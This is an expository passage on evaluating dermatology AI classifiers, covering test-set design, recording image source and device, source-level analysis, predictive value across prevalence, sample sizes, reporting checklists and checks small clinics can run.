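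Published guidelines differ on how closely test images should match the setting where a program will be used. In *Checklist for Evaluation of Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Reports in Dermatology*, Daneshjou, Barata and colleagues (2021) prefer test sets that include images unlike the training images, since these show how well a program generalises. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) want test data to be "representative of the population in whom the model is to be used". A clinic deciding whether to use a program needs test data that represent its own patients. A set like DDI is good for finding weaknesses, but its mix of biopsied lesions and matched skin tones may not resemble any clinic's patients.

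The investigators should then enrol consecutive cases, meaning every eligible lesion between two dates, whether or not a doctor wants a biopsy. Lesions that aren't biopsied need another reference standard, such as a second examination after six months or a year. Some of those diagnoses will be wrong, but leaving these lesions out would remove most of the ordinary moles that the program will be used on. The investigators should also count pictures that the program rejects.

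Before anyone knows the diagnoses, the investigators fix the program's version, its threshold and the measures they will report. A clinic that wants its own threshold should choose it on one group of patients and test it on another, as the German study of ADAE did by setting one hospital aside. The investigators also need a baseline score for the same version on archive images, broken down by diagnosis.

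The last check is for overlap between the test and training images. Investigators can compare patient and lesion identifiers, then search for near-identical images. *Use of AI in Identification of Sexually Transmitted Infections and Anogenital Dermatoses* used a program called dupeGuru to look for duplicates across public datasets. If a company keeps its training images secret, the safest test images are those taken after it finished training the version being tested, from patients new to the clinic. Investigators should also ask which clinics supplied the training images so they can exclude those clinics.

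### What to record with each picture

To find out how far a particular program has learned the circumstances of data collection rather than the disease, testers need a record of how, from whom and with what devices people collected the data. In *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (Borfitz, 2026), Leo Anthony Celi of MIT says that models are "simply learning not about the disease or the person" but about these circumstances. That is too strong for skin images, since several programs clearly recognise cancers in clinics they have never trained on.

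| Record | Possible entry | Why it may matter |
|---|---|---|
| Device and lens | Phone model, dermatoscope model, polarised light | Colours, scale bars and dark corners differ |
| Lighting and distance | Ceiling lamp, 15 cm | Tint and lesion size change |
| Operator | Nurse, doctor, patient | Framing and focus differ |
| Reason for the picture | Routine follow-up, planned biopsy | The reason predicts cancer |
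| Case selection | Every lesion examined, referrals only | Some rules admit only difficult cases |
| Reference standard | Histopathology, follow-up, expert vote | Some labels are less reliable |
| Later changes | Cropped to hide a face | Framing changes |

Even a careful study can lack some of this information. At Stanford, Rikhye and colleagues knew whether a clinician or a patient had supplied each photograph, but not whether the clinician was a doctor, a nurse or a physician assistant. They left out 20 of the 2,500 cases because the source was "unknown" or "other". To protect privacy, a researcher also cropped or removed any picture that could identify a patient, such as one showing a tattoo. Because cropping can change a classifier's output, a test should record it.

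Phones and cameras usually fill in part of the record automatically by storing their model and settings in the picture file, in a format called EXIF. Daneshjou and colleagues ask researchers to keep this information. When nobody knows an entry, writing "unknown" is better than guessing, because the analyst can then check whether the program does worse on those pictures.

People can add other details later by looking at the pictures, though they can seldom tell why a picture was taken. For the 2019 ISIC challenge, Combalia and colleagues paid medical students to label hair, crust, ulceration and pen marks.

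Even a complete record won't help if doctors choose the device based on how suspicious a lesion looks. If a clinic uses its best dermatoscope only on lesions that look dangerous, almost all the cancers will come from one device and almost all the harmless moles from another. No later analysis can then confidently separate the effect of the device from the effect of the diagnosis. The clinic can avoid this by choosing the device at random or switching devices every day regardless of the patients.

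### Analysing the results by source

The analysis should start with separate results for each clinic and device. In the 2019 ISIC challenge, the best algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 63.6% overall, but 82.0% on images from Vienna and 58.8% on images from Barcelona. The overall figure would have been different if the organisers had included more images from Vienna.

A pooled AUC can be too high, as in the invented example of a program that recognised only the clinic, but it can also be too low. Suppose a program has an AUC of 0.90 at each of two clinics with the same share of cancers, but one clinic's camera raises every score so much that its benign lesions score like the other clinic's cancers. If the clinics supply equal numbers of images, half of all pairs of malignant and benign images come from a single clinic, and the program ranks 90% of these correctly. In another quarter, the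 cancer comes from the clinic with low scores and the benign lesion from the clinic with high scores, so the program ranks only half correctly. In the last quarter, the clinics are reversed, and the program ranks almost all pairs correctly. If scores follow bell curves, the pooled AUC is about 0.82, even though the AUC at each clinic is 0.90.

Next, the investigators can train a second program to guess the source from the picture, comparing only pictures with the same diagnosis. If the second program does no better than chance, the classifier probably has no strong source cue to use. If it succeeds, a cue exists, but the classifier may not use it, as happened with one network and the microscope lens in the ICON experiment. The cue may also come from the patients rather than the camera, since sun damage can indicate which clinic a picture came from.

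Reweighting the cases to a common disease mix then estimates how much of the loss comes from differences in how common each diagnosis is. As the Stanford study showed, investigators should do this in both directions, weighting the new test to match the archive's mix and the archive to match the test's. They should also check how many cases the result depends on. Suppose a test has 500 lesions, including ten melanomas, and melanomas make up 20% of the archive. After the test is reweighted to match the archive, those ten pictures determine a fifth of the accuracy figure, and each one the program misses lowers accuracy by two percentage points.

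The best evidence about how photography affects a classifier comes from photographing the same lesions with two devices at the same visit. The investigators should choose the lesions at random, vary which device comes first, and take two pictures with each device, because a classifier's output can differ even between two photographs from the same device. If 12 of 100 lesions get a different output on a retake with the same device and 14 get a different output with the other device, switching devices adds little variation.

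The investigators could also ask the same doctors to judge pictures from both the archive and the new clinic. The table shows which causes of a drop each comparison can separate.

| Step | What it helps isolate | What it can't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Results within each source | Credit for recognising the source | Why one source is harder |
| Guessing the source from the picture | Whether a source cue exists | Whether the classifier uses it |
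| Reweighting the diagnoses | A change in the disease mix | Harder cases of the same disease |
| Two devices on each lesion | The effect of the device | Patients, case selection and labels |
| The same doctors on both sets | How hard the cases are for people | Problems only the program has |

For example, suppose a program finds 90% of the melanomas in an archive but only 75% in a new clinic that uses phones. The clinic also photographed its melanomas with the dermatoscope used for the archive, and the program finds 84% from those pictures. Changing the device therefore accounts for 9 of the 15 points. The other 6 must have another cause, such as earlier melanomas or different patients. If dermatologists also do about 6 points worse on the clinic's dermoscopic pictures than on the archive's, the melanomas are probably harder to recognise. (The 9 points apply to the clinic's melanomas, and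 the phone might do less harm on the archive's easier ones.)

### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the share of flagged lesions that are cancer, called the positive predictive value, changes with how common cancer is:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The next table applies this to a program with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity that checks 1,000 lesions in each of two clinics.

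| Result | 50% of lesions are cancers | 2% of lesions are cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Cancers missed | 50 | 2 |
| Benign lesions flagged | 100 | 196 |
| Benign lesions cleared | 400 | 784 |
| Share of flagged lesions that are cancer | 82% | 8% |
| Share of cleared lesions that are cancer | 11% | 0.3% |

In the second clinic, more than nine in ten warnings are wrong, but a patient whose lesion the program clears has much less reason to worry. A company would badly mislead the second clinic by quoting the 82%, or the first by using the 0.3% to reassure it.

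The best threshold changes as well. Suppose the program learned from data in which half of the lesions were cancers, and its scores are accurate there. Pictures that score 20% are then four times as common among benign lesions as among cancers. In a clinic where 2% of lesions are cancers, the odds of cancer before seeing the picture are 1 to 49. A score of 20% lowers them to 1 to 196, a probability of about 0.5%. If the clinic's doctors want to biopsy lesions with at least a 20% chance of cancer, they would have to raise the threshold on the program's score from 20% to about 92%. The program would then raise fewer false alarms but miss more cancers.

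Like the disease-mix correction, this calculation assumes that cancers and benign lesions look the same in both places. A new camera or a different selection of cases can change the classifier's scores, and therefore its sensitivity and specificity. At the same threshold, the Korean classifier found 90% of cancers in Korea, 98% in Edinburgh and 68% on Reddit. A test should therefore report sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds, including the one chosen in advance, so that other clinics can work out what each would mean for their own patients.

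### How many cancers a test needs

If a program finds all 60 melanomas in a test, its true miss rate could still be anything up to about 5%. At a 5% miss rate, the chance of finding all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, which is just low enough to rule out that rate by the usual standard. A program that misses one melanoma in 50 would have a 30% chance of finding all 60.

If a test has no misses, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of melanomas. Showing that a program misses fewer than 1% therefore takes about 300 melanomas with no misses. Where 2% of lesions are melanomas, the investigators would have to enrol about 15,000 consecutive lesions to find that many. The upper limit rises when they divide the results by source. If the 60 melanomas come equally from four cameras, finding all 15 from one camera is compatible with a miss rate of up to 18% for that camera.

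Melanomas are much more common among biopsied lesions, which is a good reason for researchers to study them. A reasonable compromise is to measure specificity on consecutive lesions and sensitivity on an extra group of biopsied melanomas, and to report the two groups separately. The extra group won't include melanomas that doctors overlooked, so the program may look more sensitive than it is.

Comparing two settings takes even more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, a study needs about 200 cancers from each setting, or 400 in all. A study that photographs the same cancers with two devices needs far fewer. If the AI finds 12% of the cancers only in the first device's photos and 2% only in the second's, sensitivity also falls by 10 points, but about 110 cancers are enough to detect it.

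### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Several groups have published lists of what a study or dataset should report. Nineteen members of ISIC's AI working group wrote CLEAR Derm, a 25-item checklist for skin images. TRIPOD+AI covers all medical prediction models in 27 items, many with several parts. STARD-AI covers tests of diagnostic accuracy. More than 240 people helped develop it, and 18 of its items are new or differ from the 2015 version for ordinary diagnostic tests (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*).

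| Information | CLEAR Derm | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Yes | Not by name | Yes |
| Who took the picture | Yes | Not by name | Not by name |
| Reason for the picture | No | No | Partly |
| Case selection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How test data differ from training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning behind the sample size | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results for each source | If possible | If examined | If analysed |
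| The same lesion on two devices | No | No | No |

CLEAR Derm gives the most detail about photography. Its list has items for "Technical acquisition details" and "Multivendor images", and the accompanying text mentions the camera, lighting, distance, colour calibration and type of clinic. It also covers whether a professional photographer, a health worker or a layperson took the picture. It recommends breaking down results by "image artifacts if possible", and uses "artifacts" broadly enough to include the camera and the clinic.

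Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers should "identify any differences between the development and evaluation data" in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors. The guideline never mentions cameras because it also has to suit models that use blood tests or questionnaires. An image classifier's main predictor is the picture, so a careful team would describe the camera when reporting these differences, but a team could satisfy the wording with much less detail.

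*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes the "Devices (manufacturer, model) that were used to capture data" and whether the data were collected routinely or for the study, which partly explains why a picture was taken. For external tests, it also includes "an assessment of how this differs from the training, validation and test sets". In a copy completed for a study of sound recordings, the researchers noted where they had reported each item but left the line for sample size blank. A completed checklist can reveal such a gap, but it doesn't make the study any stronger.

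The fourth set of guidelines is mainly for datasets. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the 29 STANDING Together recommendations, 18 for people who document datasets and 11 for people who use them. The glossary defines a dataset's origin as "the original event or context in which data were generated" and distinguishes this from any older datasets that went into the dataset. The distinction is useful for skin images because researchers often repackage them. DermaMNIST, for example, is a repackaged version of HAM10000.

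STANDING Together also comes closest to recommending a record of why each picture was taken. Its examples of metadata (information about the data) include why a doctor requested a chest X-ray and which machine took it. The recommendations focus on bias between groups of patients, but the same records would help explain a drop in accuracy between clinics. Alderman and colleagues want the documentation to list any information that isn't available.

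None of the three checklists has an item for pictures of the same lesion from two devices, a test of whether the source is visible, or results reweighted to a common disease mix. Collins and colleagues point out that TRIPOD+AI covers how to report a study, not how to conduct one, so the omission isn't exactly an oversight. Still, a study can report everything on the list and be unable to explain why accuracy fell.

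Missing information can also prevent a test altogether. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* tested apps on 102 images from DDI but left out one app, Aysa, because it asks for the patient's age and symptoms, which DDI doesn't include.

Evidence on how often studies report such details is better for eye imaging than for skin. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Study flags evidence gaps in AI eye imaging devices* describes a review of 36 approved products, 19% of which had no peer-reviewed data on accuracy or outcomes. Among 131 evaluations of the others, 52% reported the patients' age, 51% their sex and 21% their ethnicity, and most used archived images. Hospitals record age and sex routinely, so details such as the lamp or the reason for the picture are probably missing even more often. Skin studies may report all these details more or less often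 than eye studies do.

The review of 125 skin studies by Sonune and colleagues may give too favourable a picture of the field because they left out studies of private datasets that didn't adequately describe where the images came from, how experts labelled them or how the test worked. The studies they kept probably describe their data better than average.

### Whether each clinic needs its own test

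Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model" and prefer the word "evaluation". In their view, a test shows how a program did on certain patients at a certain time, so every clinic needs to recheck the program and keep checking it. ADAE's results support this, because its AUC was much lower at one German hospital than at the others, and its specificity differed greatly between two dermatologists in the New York study. A single external test in either country could have given a very different impression of ADAE, depending on who enrolled the patients.

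A small clinic sees too few melanomas to measure the most important result, the share the program misses. If it examines 500 lesions a year and 2% are melanomas, it will see about ten melanomas a year and need six years to collect 60. Even if the program finds all ten in the first year, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The clinic would also need to follow up every patient the program cleared, or it might never learn about the melanomas the program missed. Adapting the program may also be impractical, since the methods that worked at Stanford used about 450 local cases with diagnoses from specialists.

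Small clinics can do some useful checks cheaply. The 490 benign lesions would be enough to measure specificity to within about 4 percentage points, if someone confirms they are benign. To check a new phone, staff could photograph 50 lesions with both the old phone and the new one and compare the program's answers. This requires no biopsies because it only tests whether the answers change. If the program displays its scores, staff can also see whether the new phone lowers them, even if all 50 lesions are benign. Lower scores could cause the program to miss melanomas.

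Tracking the share of lesions the program flags is even easier, but it gives little warning of missed cancers. With 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the program would flag 21.4% of this clinic's lesions. If its sensitivity fell to 45%, it would miss more than half of the melanomas but still flag 20.5% of lesions, a difference the clinic would hardly notice. A jump from 21% to 40% would be obvious, but it could come from a new camera, a software update or a change in the patients. Rerunning the program on a fixed set of stored pictures after each update would show whether the software had changed.

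The Paragon Health Institute, a US policy organisation, favours checking each patient's image instead. If an image is unlike those the developers used, the doctor could ignore the program's answer, trust it less or look for other evidence. A small clinic could afford this if the check came with the product. But the program can still be wrong about an image that resembles the developers' images, as may have happened with the MoleMax images in the ISIC challenge.

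The practical way to measure sensitivity is for clinics to work together. Ten clinics of this size would see 60 melanomas in about seven months. They would have to use the same version of the program, record the same details and look at each clinic's results before combining them. A regional cancer registry could later identify melanomas in patients the program had cleared, which no clinic could do reliably from its own records. If a large external test has already found no difference between the clinics' two dermatoscopes on the same lesions, the clinics can spend their time on what the test didn't cover, such as their own patients and referral habits.
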